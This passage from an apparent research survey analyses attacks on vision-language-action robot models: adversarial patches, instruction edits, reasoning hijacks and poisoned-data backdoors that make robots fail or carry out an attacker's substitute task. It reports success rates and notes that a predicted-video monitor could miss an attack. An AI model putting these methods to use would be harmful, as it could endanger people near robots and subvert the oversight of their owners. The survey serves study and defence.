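How a model represents actions probably matters, but no representation was safest against every attack. The low figures for π0-FAST in AttackVLA show that one attack designed around OpenVLA worked poorly on that model, but they are little evidence of how it would fare against an attack designed for it.

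### Why a chosen task is harder to produce

Better objectives would still have to overcome some basic differences between breaking a task and completing one. The simplest is that far fewer sequences of actions complete a task than break it. OpenVLA picks one of 256 values for each of seven numbers, which gives about 7 × 10¹⁶ possible actions at every step, and a run takes many steps. The hand can take many different paths to put the chicken in the bin, but the sequences that do so are a tiny share of the total, and nearly all the others count as failures. That is why even a harmless patch raised the failure rate in Han and colleagues' tests, while random noise hardly ever completed the attacker's task in Ye and colleagues' tests.

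A task also needs actions that change with the scene. An attacker who optimises a patch to produce one chosen action, on average, across many camera images gets at best a steady push toward that action. The patch may move the hand left to the chicken, but it will keep pushing the hand left after it gets there.

Han and colleagues explain why it is hard to use an image to make a robot do more than fail or stop. An attacker can make an image model recognise a dog by adding dog-like features, but an action such as "move two centimetres left" has no visual form. At each step, the image needed to produce that movement depends on the instruction, the scene and the position of the arm. They therefore optimise one patch over many scenes to produce a common action, an approach much better suited to stopping the arm than to making it perform a task.

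This limit comes from the usual attack objectives, not from the use of a fixed image. A model's output depends on both the patch and the scene, so the same patch can cause different movements as the scene changes. For instance, if a patch made the model treat the chicken as the cup, the model would generate the movements to approach and grasp it by itself. Ye and colleagues used a fixed change to the whole image to make robots complete the attacker's task in about three-quarters of simulated trials on new layouts.

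The attacker then needs to know the right action at each moment. An obvious source is a recording of the robot doing the substitute task, but the recorded movements no longer fit once the attack has changed where the hand is. Puthumanaillam and colleagues express this as a bound on how far the attacked run can end from a successful one:

final deviation ≤ L × (αᴷ⁻¹ε₀ + αᴷ⁻²ε₁ + … + εₖ₋₁)

K is the number of times the model plans, and each ε is the gap between the attacked action and the action that would serve the attacker's task from the same position. L measures how strongly an action affects the scene, and α measures how much a deviation grows from one planning step to the next. If K is 50 and α is 1.05, an error at the first step counts about eleven times as much as the same error at the last, because 1.05⁴⁹ is about 11.

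This growth helps an attacker who wants the robot to fail, but an attacker who wants it to perform a chosen task has to keep the whole sum small. The bound guarantees success when the errors are small enough, but it doesn't prove that larger errors cause a miss. It also assumes that small changes have proportionately small effects. That is doubtful during grasping, when a few millimetres can determine whether the robot holds the object.

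The same patch also has to work for every stage of the task. A change that improves the release may spoil the grasp, and a robot that has not grasped the chicken cannot drop it in the bin. An attacker who only wants the robot to fail does not have this problem, because there is no earlier progress to protect. Ye and colleagues checked after each round of optimisation how far the robot got through the attacker's task. When they picked the moments to work on at random, the robot got further after 27.5% of rounds and less far after 21.9%. When they concentrated on the point where the robot got stuck and protected the earlier stages, these figures changed to 61.6% and 7.7%.

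The fine division into bins makes both disruptive and targeted attacks harder. Moving the output by one bin is too little to cause a failure, so disruptive attacks need large errors, though not accurate ones. A targeted attack has to be accurate as well as strong. In Wang and colleagues' forced-value tests, the average miss was 7 to 19 bins. This made no difference to a score based on failure, but the same error repeated over an approach could leave the gripper beside the object.

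A substitute task also has to be one the robot can already do, because an altered image or instruction adds no skills to a trained model. When Puthumanaillam and colleagues gave the attacker's task as a plain instruction, π0.5 completed it in 91.7% of episodes, but an older model called Octo completed it in only 70.8%. The robot must also be able to continue from wherever the attack has left it. Ye and colleagues list this among the limits of their method, which relies on what the model would do next if the attacker's task were its instruction. If the model cannot recover from an awkward position, those actions don't help the attacker. Making a robot fail requires no such ability, and a high failure rate is easier to reach with a weak model.

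Finally, making a robot fail takes less work to set up and measure than making it do a substitute task. LIBERO already checks whether the proper task is complete, and one patch from Wang and colleagues could be tried on all forty tasks. Ye and colleagues prepared a separate image change for every model and pair of tasks, used successful runs of the substitute task as a guide, and needed a way to check whether the attacker's goal was met. They tested five pairs of tasks in each setting. Researchers who poison training data also need demonstrations of the substitute task. Pan and colleagues note that security evaluations of these models have relied almost entirely on whether the proper task succeeded, so a disruptive attack is also easier to compare with earlier work.

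### The arithmetic of five stages

A small calculation shows how much these differences can matter. Suppose a substitute task has five stages: approach, grasp, lift, carry and release. An attack that gets the robot through each stage 90% of the time completes the task in

0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of runs.

Now suppose a much weaker attack only wants the proper task to fail, and breaks each of its five stages 30% of the time. The robot fails in

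1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83% of runs.

The steering attack would have to get the robot through each stage about 96% of the time to complete its task in 83% of runs. At 30% per stage, it would complete about one run in 400.

Multiplying the rates assumes that the stages are independent, meaning that the chance of success at each stage does not depend on what happened earlier. It also assumes that the robot gets only one attempt at each stage. Both assumptions may be wrong, and changing them can reverse the result.

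| Assumption | Steering attack, 90% per stage | Breaking attack, 30% per stage |
|---|---|---|
| Independent stages, one attempt each | 59% complete the task | 83% fail |
| Independent stages, one retry each | 95% complete the task | 38% fail |
| All five stages succeed or fail together | 90% complete the task | 30% fail |

The second row allows for feedback, meaning that a robot can see it has missed the object and try again, as one model did with the green pepper in Kim and colleagues' tests. The steering attack then fails at a stage only if both attempts fail, which happens 1% of the time. The breaking attack has to succeed on both attempts, which happens 9% of the time.

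In the third row, whether the attack works depends on the scene. If every stage succeeds in the same 90% of scenes, the attack finishes in 90% of runs, however many stages it has.

Real attacks probably fall between these rows. A patch that spoiled the first grasp is still in view during the second, so the two attempts are not independent, and the object may have rolled out of reach. For the steering attack, a retry helps only if the model is still pursuing the attacker's task. If the attack only pushes the hand while the model is still trying to reach the cup, feedback works against the attacker, because each correction moves the hand back toward the cup.

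### When an attack changes the goal

Feedback helps the attacker if the model itself is working toward the wrong goal. The model can already grasp, lift and release, and it corrects its own mistakes along the way, so the attacker doesn't have to supply those movements.

The best evidence for this comes from Puthumanaillam and colleagues, who tested nine models in LIBERO after making small changes to the written instruction. In episodes where π0-FAST could do both the proper task and the attacker's when asked plainly, it failed the proper task in 96.9% and reached the attacker's final state in 96.2%. These two rates differed by at most 1.4 percentage points for each of the nine models, so almost every failure was the one the attacker wanted. If the five stages were independent, an attack would have to succeed more than 99% of the time at each one to reach 96.2% overall, which is hard to imagine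 if it had to steer every movement.

To find where the change took effect inside π0.5, the researchers restored parts of the model's internal activity, one at a time, to their values under the original instruction. Restoring the activity for the altered destination word removed the pull toward the attacker's task in the first movements. Restoring it for words such as "put" or "bowl" had little effect. The attack seems to have changed the model's destination without damaging its ability to get there.

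These rates look favourable because they exclude some episodes and come from a fresh search in each of the others. Even so, π0-FAST is the model whose failure rate barely rose in AttackVLA when the attack forced chosen action values. The two tests differ too much to compare their numbers directly, but they show that a model can resist an attack on its movements and still be vulnerable to one on its goal.

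Changing a model's goal is not always enough to make the robot carry out the attacker's task. Ye and colleagues tested patches on InstructVLA, a model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. On new layouts, patches optimised to change only the written reasoning completed the attacker's task in 10.4% of trials, and patches optimised to change only the movements did so in 9.6%. An earlier attack that optimised both together reached 44.0%. In this model, the written reasoning evidently did not determine the movements by itself.

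An attacker also can't exploit a skill that the robot doesn't have. Li and colleagues give this as their reason for using backdoors, since poisoned training data can teach a model a new behaviour.

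## How far can altered inputs steer a trained model?

Researchers have used altered images, objects and instructions to control much of a robot's behaviour, from the direction its hand moves to the task it completes, without changing the model's weights. The more ambitious attacks tend to change the model's goal and let the model generate the movements. Most of the groups also tried their attacks on real robots, but their most detailed results come from simulation.

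### One chosen movement

*Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models* (Jones and colleagues, 2025) added optimised text to an instruction to make OpenVLA output a chosen low-level action, which gives the attacker control over one movement. The attack is white-box because it uses the model's gradients to find the text. According to Puthumanaillam and colleagues, the attacker supplies the text once, at the start of a run, and the robot can keep producing the chosen action for many steps while the camera image changes. RoboGCG, the attack of this type in Li and colleagues' benchmark, often froze the arm on OpenVLA but rarely or never on the other two models.

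Dai and colleagues also aimed at a single movement, but through the camera image. They attacked eight world action models, which predict a short video as well as actions. For each model, they used its weights to compute one faint change to the image, then added it to every frame from every camera in every task of a benchmark suite. The attack pushes one of the action numbers, which moves the hand along one axis, toward its highest value in the training data. It doesn't constrain the other numbers, so the attacker doesn't control how the hand turns or when the gripper closes. The attack is also digital, so the attacker has to alter the image after the camera has taken it, which a printed patch would not require.

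On LIBERO, three of the four tested models completed 94% to 100% of tasks without an attack and none under attack. The attack moved the chosen value toward its target by 56% to 91% of half its range. Noise of the same strength left success rates between 52% and 99% and moved the value by at most 1.4% on the same scale, in either direction. Results were similar for seven models on RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. The attack cut their success rates from 87–94% to 2% or less and shifted the value by 29% to 85%, while noise shifted it by at most 0.2%.

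The fourth LIBERO model, LingBot-VA, was much harder to steer. The value the attacker chose to shift moved by only 18% to 20%, yet the model's success rate fell from 92–100% to 2–11%. Even a modest push in one direction is enough to ruin almost every task, so the near-total failure of all these models is weak evidence of how much control the attacker had.

Some researchers have suggested that a person or an automatic monitor could check the predicted video before the robot acts. Dai and colleagues therefore tried a version of the attack that also keeps the video close to normal. On one model, FastWAM-Joint, it still moved the chosen value by 39% to 68%. They then had a simulated robot carry out the actions from 200 starting positions. Its hand ended up 13 centimetres from its normal position on average, but in 186 of the 200 cases the predicted video looked more like the unattacked run than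 the attacked one, so a monitor relying on the video could easily have missed the attack.

They also looked for the parts of the network that carry the attack. In six of the eight models, they removed 72% to 96% of the push by resetting about 0.4% of the neurons they examined to their normal values. In four models, the same small set of neurons carried most of the push in all 50 RoboTwin tasks. This looks like a general pull in one direction whatever the robot is doing, with no sign that the attack replaces one task with another.

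Han and colleagues targeted whole actions, such as staying still or moving forward. They used an image generator to make natural-looking patches, in a white-box and a black-box version. The black-box version needs only the actions that the model outputs, but its default budget is about 205,000 queries per patch. An outsider would probably struggle to make that many queries unnoticed.

The table shows their failure rates for OpenVLA, averaged over the four LIBERO suites, alongside attack precision (the share of steps that match the target action).

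| Condition | Failure rate | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 23.5% | 25.0% |
| Harmless patch | 39.5% | – |
| Black-box attack | 86.0% | 67.3% |
| White-box attack | 100% | 82.0% |

The white-box patch made every run fail, but the robot deviated from the target action in almost a fifth of its steps. Precision varied by suite, from 61% to 99% for the white-box patch and from 48% to 84% for the black-box one. The target action seems to have been stopping the arm, since Han and colleagues describe the result as freezing.

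The missing figure for the harmless patch matters because a confused robot may stop and wait until time runs out, and every step it spends waiting would count as a match. But such waiting can't explain most of the effect. The harmless patch caused 16 percentage points more failures than no patch. If the arm stayed still throughout each of those extra failed runs, and nothing else changed, precision would rise from 25% to at most 41%. Both attacks scored well above that, so the patches probably did steer the model toward stillness. Cleaning up the camera image offered little protection. The robot failed 90% of its attacked runs even under the strongest JPEG compression that Han and colleagues tried.

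### Chosen objects

A constant push can't reliably bring a robot's gripper to an object. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, therefore used an objective that depends on the positions of both. They covered a simulated mustard bottle with a pattern optimised to turn the gripper toward the bottle and bring it closer from wherever it was, while the robot's proper task was to reach a can of soup.

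The attacked model was much simpler than a VLA. It was a small image network that took no instructions and had learned by trial and error only to reach the can. Its only camera was mounted at the gripper, so the view changed with every movement. Lee and colleagues had full access to the network when they made the pattern.

Averaged over starting distances, the gripper went to the bottle in 80.4% of runs and failed to reach the can in 81.8%, so nearly every failure was the one the attackers wanted. The attack worked best from far away, with the gripper going to the bottle in 97.4% of runs that started 69 to 80 centimetres away but only 61.6% of those that started 25 to 36 centimetres away. In a separate test with different viewing angles, the bottle attracted the gripper in 57.9% of runs, compared with 39.9% for a flat patch. Most of the gap came from oblique angles, where a flat patch looks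 like a sliver.

Lee and colleagues also made a pattern optimised only to cause wrong movements. It attracted the gripper in 0.04% of runs and caused failure in only 15.2%. This is unusual, because failure is normally easier to cause than a chosen movement. When the untargeted pattern disturbed the robot, the bottle soon left the camera's view and the robot recovered. The targeted pattern made the robot approach the bottle, which kept the bottle in view and the attack working. The 0.04% figure also makes it unlikely that the gripper simply goes to any bottle with a strange pattern.

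These results show that an attacker could control which object the robot approached. This policy had never learned to grasp anything, so the results don't show whether an attacker could make a robot pick up the object.

In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) placed a patch on the table underneath one of the objects in the robot's task, and the robot usually failed when it tried to handle that object. The attacker can disrupt a different object by moving the patch. They optimised the patch with full access to one world action model, FastWAM, and used it unchanged on that model and four others. The objective rewarded any large change in the signals from which FastWAM computes its actions, without specifying what the robot should do instead.

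The patches lowered FastWAM's success rate much more when placed under a task object than elsewhere on the table. FastWAM completed 95.5% of LIBERO tasks with no patch, 33% to 35% with one of the two patches under a task object, and 73% to 86% with the same patches elsewhere. A patch of random colours under the object lowered the success rate to 62%, so some of the effect comes from putting any unfamiliar pattern there.

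The evidence that an attacker can select which object the robot mishandles comes from six LIBERO-Long tasks in which the robot has to move two objects. Liu, Lin and colleagues tested two patches, placing each under the second object for 300 trials. The robot completed the whole task in only 10 trials with one patch and 7 with the other, but it handled the first object correctly in 87% and 90% of the failed trials, respectively. On π0, these percentages were lower, at 63% and 69%.

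This is weaker evidence of selection than it looks, because the second object might be the more common point of failure wherever the patch is. The robot handles it later in the task, when any disturbance has had more time to build up. A stronger test would put the patch under the first object and count how often the robot still handled the second one correctly. Liu, Lin and colleagues do report from their videos that most failures happened during work on the second object. Even so, the attacker chooses only where the task fails. The attack doesn't make the robot pick up a different object or move the same object to a different place, so it falls between unspecified failure and control over a chosen object.

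### Changing the reasoning before the movement

Some VLAs produce a chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning steps, before they move. The reasoning often specifies what the robot is about to do, which gives an attacker a more direct way to change the robot's goal. *TRAP* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, attacked three models of this type. InstructVLA writes its reasoning as subtasks in words. GraspVLA marks the object it will grasp with a box in the image and then predicts how to grip it. MolmoACT draws its predicted path for the hand.

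The first test measured how closely each model follows its own reasoning, without a patch. Each model received reasoning from one task and the instruction for another. GraspVLA carried out the task in the reasoning in 94.2% of runs and the task in the instruction in none. The other two models had no clear preference. InstructVLA did the reasoning's task in 16.4% of runs and the instruction's in 13.4%, and for MolmoACT the figures were 12.9% and 16.3%. Both models mostly did neither, but they also completed only about half of their ordinary tasks.

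The attack uses a patch on the table and leaves the instruction as it was. Huang, Zhu and colleagues had full access to each model and optimised the patch to reduce

mismatch with the attacker's reasoning + λ × mismatch with the attacker's movements

where λ sets the relative weight of the two terms. They also tested attacks on the reasoning alone and on the movements alone. Each model faced five pairs of tasks, e.g. picking up a Coke can when the user had asked for an orange. The table gives the target completion rates.

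| What the patch was meant to change | MolmoACT | InstructVLA | GraspVLA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random noise) | 1.0% | 3.4% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Movements only | 9.7% | 6.8% | 0.0% | 5.5% |
| Reasoning only | 49.5% | 4.0% | 69.0% | 40.9% |
| Both | 48.1% | 33.7% | 75.8% | 52.5% |

The combined attack did almost as well on new object layouts, at 51.6%. The tasks for MolmoACT and InstructVLA also included at least one object that neither the user nor the attacker had asked for, to test whether the patch steered the robot to the attacker's target or just away from the instructed object.

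Most of the attacker's tasks were to pick up one object instead of another, and the simulator used physical contact to determine whether a task was complete. The results are therefore good evidence that an attacker can control which object the robot chooses, but weaker evidence that an attacker can make it carry out a complete substitute task. Huang, Zhu and colleagues say they haven't tested long tasks that need complex reasoning.

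When the patch attacked only InstructVLA's reasoning, the model wrote the attacker's subtasks but often repeated the same action. Its internal activity had moved far from anything seen in normal runs. The combined attack kept that activity closer to normal, which probably explains why the robot could still carry out a useful sequence of movements.

The attack also depended heavily on the user's wording. When Huang, Zhu and colleagues rephrased the instructions for the tasks on which it had worked best, the target completion rate fell from 72.0% to 53.6% on MolmoACT and from 67.4% to 15.7% on InstructVLA. They suggest that the patch becomes tied to the name of a particular object, so that mentioning the orange, for instance, sets off the attack.

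They then tried to make one patch that would produce the same behaviour under many instructions. When the instruction referred to other objects on the table, the patch worked in 0.7% of trials on MolmoACT, 6.0% on GraspVLA and 25.0% on InstructVLA. When it referred to something that wasn't there, or was too vague to pick out an object, the rates rose to 35.7%, 21.0% and 65.0%. A patch probably works better when the user's request doesn't refer to something the robot can see. In ordinary use, requests usually do refer to visible objects, so a patch that can replace any goal is not yet possible.

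A patch can also nearly stop the robot if it competes with the user's instruction without overriding it. MolmoACT followed the instruction with a small patch, hardly moved with a slightly larger one, and went for the attacker's object with one larger still.

### Changing a few characters of the instruction

Puthumanaillam and colleagues altered the instruction itself. Suppose the user wants a bowl on the stove and the attacker wants it on the plate. The attacker may change a few characters, but a person must still be able to read the text as the original request. The altered text can't mention the plate or contain anything that looks like a correction. Successful attacks typically changed between two and five characters.

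The attacker doesn't need the model's weights, but does need to run it many times in the same scene. The search compares the actions the model takes under each altered instruction with those it would take if plainly asked to do the attacker's task. It compares them at the positions the attacked robot actually reaches, so the target actions remain useful when the robot leaves its original path.

Puthumanaillam and colleagues count an attack as a success only if the robot completes the entire substitute task. Success rates on nine models ranged from 82.8% on VLA-0, which writes its actions as ordinary text, to 97.5% on π0.5, and seven were above 90%. These rates leave out the episodes that their rule excludes. If those episodes counted as misses, the highest possible rate would be between about 63% and 90%, depending on the model.

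Task length made surprisingly little difference, with success rates on LIBERO-Long only 3 to 10 percentage points lower than on LIBERO-Spatial. The small drop fits better with an attack that changes the robot's goal once than with one that has to steer every movement, although the comparison excludes long tasks that the model couldn't do anyway. In runs that the researchers followed step by step, the robot's actions were usually closer to those for the attacker's task than to those for the original task, especially where the two tasks required different movements.

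In simulation, Puthumanaillam and colleagues judged each altered instruction on a single run, and they fixed the random seed for models that generate movements from noise. Even a high success rate therefore doesn't show how reliably the same instruction would work again with the objects in slightly different places.

The attack is also fairly easy to disrupt if the robot's owner checks instructions before they reach the model. On the LIBERO-Goal suite, a spelling corrector reduced the attack's success rate against π0.5 from 95.1% to 31.8%. Replacing each instruction with the closest one on a list of known tasks reduced it to 7.4%, and the robot kept about 94% of its normal performance. The second defence suits a robot with a short list of jobs but would be less practical for one that has to accept any request.

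### Does changing the goal give more control?

Across these attacks, more demanding outcomes did not consistently occur less often. The table lists the outcome each attacker specified and how often it occurred. For the patch underneath an object, the percentage is the share of all trials in which the robot handled the first object correctly and then failed the task.

| Altered input | What the attacker specified | How often it happened | Level of control |
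|---|---|---|---|
| Text that forces an action | The arm stays still | 79% of OpenVLA runs | A stopped arm |
| Faint change to the whole image | One action value rises to its maximum | No completion rate; average shift of 18% to 91% | One chosen direction |
| Natural-looking patch | A target action, apparently stillness | 67% to 82% of steps | A stopped arm |
| Patterned bottle | The gripper goes to the bottle | 58% to 80% of runs | A chosen object, without a grasp |
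| Patch underneath an object | The robot fails with that object | 84% to 88% of runs | A chosen point of failure |
| Patch that changes reasoning and movements | Mostly, the robot picks up another object | 34% to 76% of runs | A chosen object |
| A few altered characters | The scene ends in a different state | 83% to 98% of eligible episodes | A substitute task |

The most demanding outcome has the highest rates, but the rows measure different things. Dai and colleagues never tried to complete a task, so their results can't show that an attack on movements would fail to complete one. Attackers who change the instruction also have an advantage over those who change the image, because the user states the goal in the instruction. A patch leaves the instruction for the proper task in place and has to overcome it.

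Huang, Zhu and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, since they used patches against both reasoning and movements on the same models and tasks. On average, the attack on reasoning completed the attacker's task in 40.9% of trials and the attack on movements in 5.5%. This difference comes from two of the three models. On the third, InstructVLA, neither attack did much better than noise, and Ye and colleagues found almost no difference between the two approaches on the same model.

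GraspVLA most clearly supports the idea that changing the goal works better. Its reasoning marks the object to grasp, the attack changed only that mark, and the model had already been shown to follow its reasoning over the instruction. MolmoACT is harder to interpret because its reasoning is a planned path for the hand, and changing that path changes the intended movement as much as the goal.

The attack on movements may also have been weaker than it needed to be. Huang, Zhu and colleagues optimised their patches on recorded images from normal runs. The recorded movements stop fitting once the robot strays from those runs, whereas "pick up the Coke can" remains the right goal wherever the hand is. This is a real advantage of attacking the goal, but an attacker could get around the problem by working out new target movements as the robot's position changes.

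Lee and colleagues' experiment suggests that targeting movement alone can redirect a robot. When they rewarded only movement toward the bottle, recalculated for each position, the gripper went to the bottle in 78.1% of runs. When they rewarded only a shift in the network's attention from the can to the bottle, it did so in 73.8%. Changing the movements was therefore at least as effective as changing what the network attended to. However, this robot can only reach for things, so moving toward the bottle is almost the same as having the bottle as a goal.

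Ye and colleagues' method, which takes its target movements from the model itself, used patches to redirect two flow-matching models, one in about two-thirds of trials and the other in about half. The rate for the attack on movements in *TRAP* was 5.5%. The models and tasks differed, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but the higher ones show that an attack defined by movements can produce a substitute task.

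An attack optimised to produce certain movements may still work by changing the goal. Puthumanaillam and colleagues scored their altered instructions only by the resulting movements, yet the effect inside π0.5 came mainly from the altered destination word. The evidence about what changes inside the model is thin, because their test covered only the first movements after the attack, in one model.

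The experiments support the conclusion that changing the goal gives an attacker more control than repeatedly forcing the same movement, provided that the model's movements follow the goal. They don't establish that changing the goal works better than choosing new target movements as the scene changes. To find out, researchers would need to try both attacks on the same models and tasks, with the same type of altered input, and then check inside the model whether the two had changed different things.

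## Can poisoned training data implant a chosen task?

A backdoor suits task substitution because the model learns the attacker's task from poisoned demonstrations just as it learns other tasks from clean ones. It learns to adjust its movements to the scene, such as reaching left when the chicken is on the left, rather than to repeat one fixed movement.

Li and colleagues chose a backdoor because training can add new skills to a model. But they hardly tested this advantage in simulation, because they picked the attacker's tasks at random from the benchmark the model was learning anyway.

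### The training objective

In a poisoned demonstration, the trigger is present and the recorded movements carry out the attacker's task. Training on a mixture of clean and poisoned demonstrations minimises

− (average log-probability of the proper actions in clean demonstrations) − (average log-probability of the attacker's actions in poisoned demonstrations)

The first term preserves normal behaviour when there is no trigger, and the second teaches the attacker's task when there is one. With N clean demonstrations and M poisoned ones,

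poisoning rate = M ÷ (N + M)

A LIBERO suite has about 500 demonstrations, so a 1% poisoning rate means five poisoned demonstrations. The number is small only because researchers poison the data for a final round of training on a few tasks. The original OpenVLA was trained on 970,000 demonstrations, and 1% of those would be 9,700.

Poisoning only a small share of the data makes the poison harder to find but gives the model few examples of the attacker's task. Huang and colleagues found that, in ordinary training with 1% of the data poisoned, the weight change that would help the clean tasks conflicted with the one that would help the attacker's task 68% of the time. Because nearly all the data are clean, training usually favors the clean tasks.

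### From disruption to one forced action

*BadVLA*, posted in May 2025 and published at the NeurIPS conference later that year, describes an attack with no target task. The attack changes the model's representations of images that contain the trigger, so that they no longer resemble those of normal images. The rest of the model then trains only on clean data, so it never learns how to respond to images with the trigger. The attack reduced the cosine similarity between the model's representations of an image with and without the trigger from 0.98 to 0.21.

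On four LIBERO suites, the backdoored model completed 93% to 100% of its assigned tasks without the trigger and at most 5% with it. The arm usually started normally, then drifted off its path and missed the object. The paper does not show whether a backdoor could make a VLA perform a specific task chosen by the attacker.

The attack in *DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, October 2025), originally called TabVLA, gives the attacker control over one action by making the gripper open when the trigger appears. In the main tests, the trigger appeared just after the robot had lifted an object, and the attack counted as successful if the gripper opened within 0.05 seconds.

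With a visual trigger, the attack succeeded in 98.7% to 99.8% of trials at poisoning rates from 5% down to 0.31%. The training set had 432 demonstrations, so the lowest rate amounts to about one poisoned demonstration. A written trigger worked every time at 5%, but at 0.31% its success rate averaged 31% and varied greatly between training runs.

A single forced action is easy to implant because it's the same in every scene. The robot has already found, grasped and lifted the object as part of its proper task, so the backdoor only has to make it let go. The model also learned the trigger's position in the image. When Xu and colleagues moved the trigger to the centre, the visual backdoor's success rate fell from 99.5% to 0.5%.

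### From one action to a whole task

Also in October 2025, Zhou, Xiao and colleagues released *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, which describes GoBA, an attack designed to implant a complete task. The trigger is an ordinary object on the table. When it is present, the robot is meant to ignore its instruction, pick up that object and put it down in a fixed area.

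At a 10% poisoning rate, π0 completed the attacker's task in 97.0% of simulated trials, averaged over the four LIBERO suites, and OpenVLA did so in 58.4%. When the trigger was absent, both models performed their proper tasks about as well as before.

Zhou and colleagues also counted unsuccessful attempts at the attacker's task. OpenVLA touched or picked up the trigger object without finishing the task in about 37% of trials, and touched nothing in only 2% to 3%. So in most of its failures, the robot attempted the attacker's task but lacked the skill to complete it. Such failures were more common with harder objects, such as a knife, which the human demonstrators had also found difficult to grasp. With the knife as the trigger, OpenVLA finished the task in 25.6% of trials and tried but failed in 59.0%.

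The failed runs also suggest that the model had learned to react to the scene. When the arm dropped the packet of cookies that served as the trigger, it tried again. Adding two more packets cut the completion rate from 62.3% to 27.2%. In some of these runs, the arm swung back and forth between packets. In others it picked up the right one and then stopped, perhaps because another packet near the original spot made it look as though nothing had been lifted yet.

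In November 2025, Li and colleagues wrote that "all existing attacks are untargeted". This was already untrue, because GoBA had appeared a month earlier. It aimed to make the robot complete a whole task and measured success by whether the robot did so. Li and colleagues don't cite GoBA, so they may not have known about it. *DropVLA* was written entirely by people who also worked on AttackVLA, and its February 2026 version describes GoBA as goal-oriented task hijacking.

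GoBA makes the robot move the trigger object itself. BackdoorVLA, which Li and colleagues introduced, goes further in one respect because it can start a task that involves other objects. Its trigger combines an object in the scene with a phrase in the instruction.

The table gives BackdoorVLA's target completion rates at a 4% poisoning rate, with the clean success rates of the same backdoored models in brackets.

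| Suite | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | 100% (88%) | 88% (76%) | 57% (83%) |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 90% (93%) | 53% (78%) | 82% (90%) |
| LIBERO-Goal | 92% (93%) | 44% (71%) | 10% (74%) |
| LIBERO-Long | 19% (77%) | 21% (19%) | 44% (55%) |
| Average | 75% (88%) | 52% (61%) | 48% (76%) |

The average over the three models is 58.4%, which happens to equal GoBA's result on OpenVLA alone. The figure for π0-FAST is uncertain because the paper gives two. It is 48.23% in the tables comparing BackdoorVLA with earlier attacks and comparing trigger types. In the table comparing poisoning rates, it is 43.20% at the same 4% rate, and the introduction also says about 43%. The two versions differ on LIBERO-Object and LIBERO-Goal. With the lower figure, the average would be 56.7%.

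On LIBERO-Long, the average success rate over the three models falls to 28.1%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the variety of tasks and the small number of poisoned demonstrations. OpenVLA's results fit that explanation, since its success rate rose from 19% to 49% when they raised the poisoning rate to 10%. But the same increase made almost no difference to SpatialVLA and slightly lowered π0-FAST's success rate. SpatialVLA completed only 19% of its intended tasks on this suite, so it could hardly have done better on long tasks chosen by an attacker.

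Using both parts of the trigger didn't help. The phrase alone worked in 66.7% of trials on average, compared with 46.2% for the object alone. On LIBERO-Goal, the object alone worked in only 5% of trials on OpenVLA and 2% on π0-FAST. Only the instruction distinguishes the tasks in that suite, so the models may have learned to give it more weight than the scene. GoBA did work there with just an object, but it used a higher poisoning rate and a different target task.

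### Whole tasks from five demonstrations

Huang and colleagues tried to implant a whole task by poisoning only 1% of the data. They optimised the trigger object's appearance against the target model so that the object drew the model's attention more strongly. They also changed the training procedure so that the many clean demonstrations interfered less with the few poisoned ones.

They tested four models on all four LIBERO suites, with 500 triggered trials for each combination. The table gives average target completion rates.

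| Model | GoBA | BackdoorVLA | Huang and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 7.7% | 10.6% | 75.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 17.2% | 16.8% | 79.0% |
| π0 | 13.3% | 17.9% | 78.3% |
| π0.5 | 13.9% | 16.6% | 80.3% |
| Average | 13.0% | 15.5% | 78.2% |

The new attack also did less damage to normal performance. On average, its clean success rates were 3.8 percentage points below published figures for unpoisoned models, compared with 8.7 points for GoBA and 9.6 for BackdoorVLA.

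The attack also worked on tasks that had no poisoned demonstrations. On LIBERO-Spatial, the five poisoned demonstrations came from five of the ten tasks, but the backdoored OpenVLA-OFT completed the attacker's task in 86.4% of trials across all ten. Its rate on the other five tasks must therefore have been at least 72.8%, even if it succeeded in every trial on the poisoned ones. By contrast, when Zhou and colleagues tested GoBA at 1%, the trigger worked only on tasks that had a poisoned demonstration of their own. The OpenVLA-OFT result is less surprising given that every LIBERO-Spatial task involves putting a bowl on a plate.

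The gap of more than 60 points probably overstates the new attack's advantage over the older ones. Zhou and colleagues had measured 22.9% for GoBA on OpenVLA at the same poisoning rate, about three times the average in the rerun, though they used other trigger objects and a different test of success. On OpenVLA-OFT, the new attack started from a model that had been trained at length on clean data, while the older attacks started from the original OpenVLA. This may be why OpenVLA-OFT's clean success rates on LIBERO-Long were 58% and 74% after the older attacks, compared with 90% after the new one.

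Testing each part of the new attack separately gives a fairer comparison. On OpenVLA-OFT and LIBERO-Spatial, the new training procedure reached 20.4% with an ordinary trigger object. The optimised object reached 68.8% with ordinary training and 86.4% with the new procedure. So most of the improvement came from the object, which the attacker can optimise only with access to the model's weights.

On LIBERO-Long, the new attack reached 68.6%, compared with 8.1% for BackdoorVLA, but only the user's task was long. The attacker's task was to pick up one bottle and put it in a marked area, which is no longer than those in the other suites. In BackdoorVLA's own tests on this suite, the attacker's tasks also came from LIBERO-Long, so they were long too. Poisoning can therefore implant a single pick-and-place task quite reliably in simulation, but the evidence that it can implant longer tasks is much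 weaker.

### Where weaker attacks break down

In the same experiments, on OpenVLA-OFT and LIBERO-Goal, GoBA made the robot fail its proper task in 94.2% of trials but complete the attacker's task in only 35.6%. The robot therefore did neither in at least 58.6% of trials. An unpoisoned model failed only 5.8% of trials with the same trigger object in view, so the backdoor had taken effect even though it usually didn't produce the attacker's task.

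To find out where the attacks went wrong, Huang and colleagues divided the attacker's task into five stages, and counted a stage only if the robot had completed all the earlier ones:

1. **Approach:** the hand comes within 8 centimetres of the trigger object.
2. **Grasp:** both fingers touch the object and close on it.
3. **Lift:** the object rises by at least 5 centimetres.
4. **Release:** the gripper opens and no longer touches the object.
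5. **Placement:** the object rests on the plate, close to its centre, and stays still.

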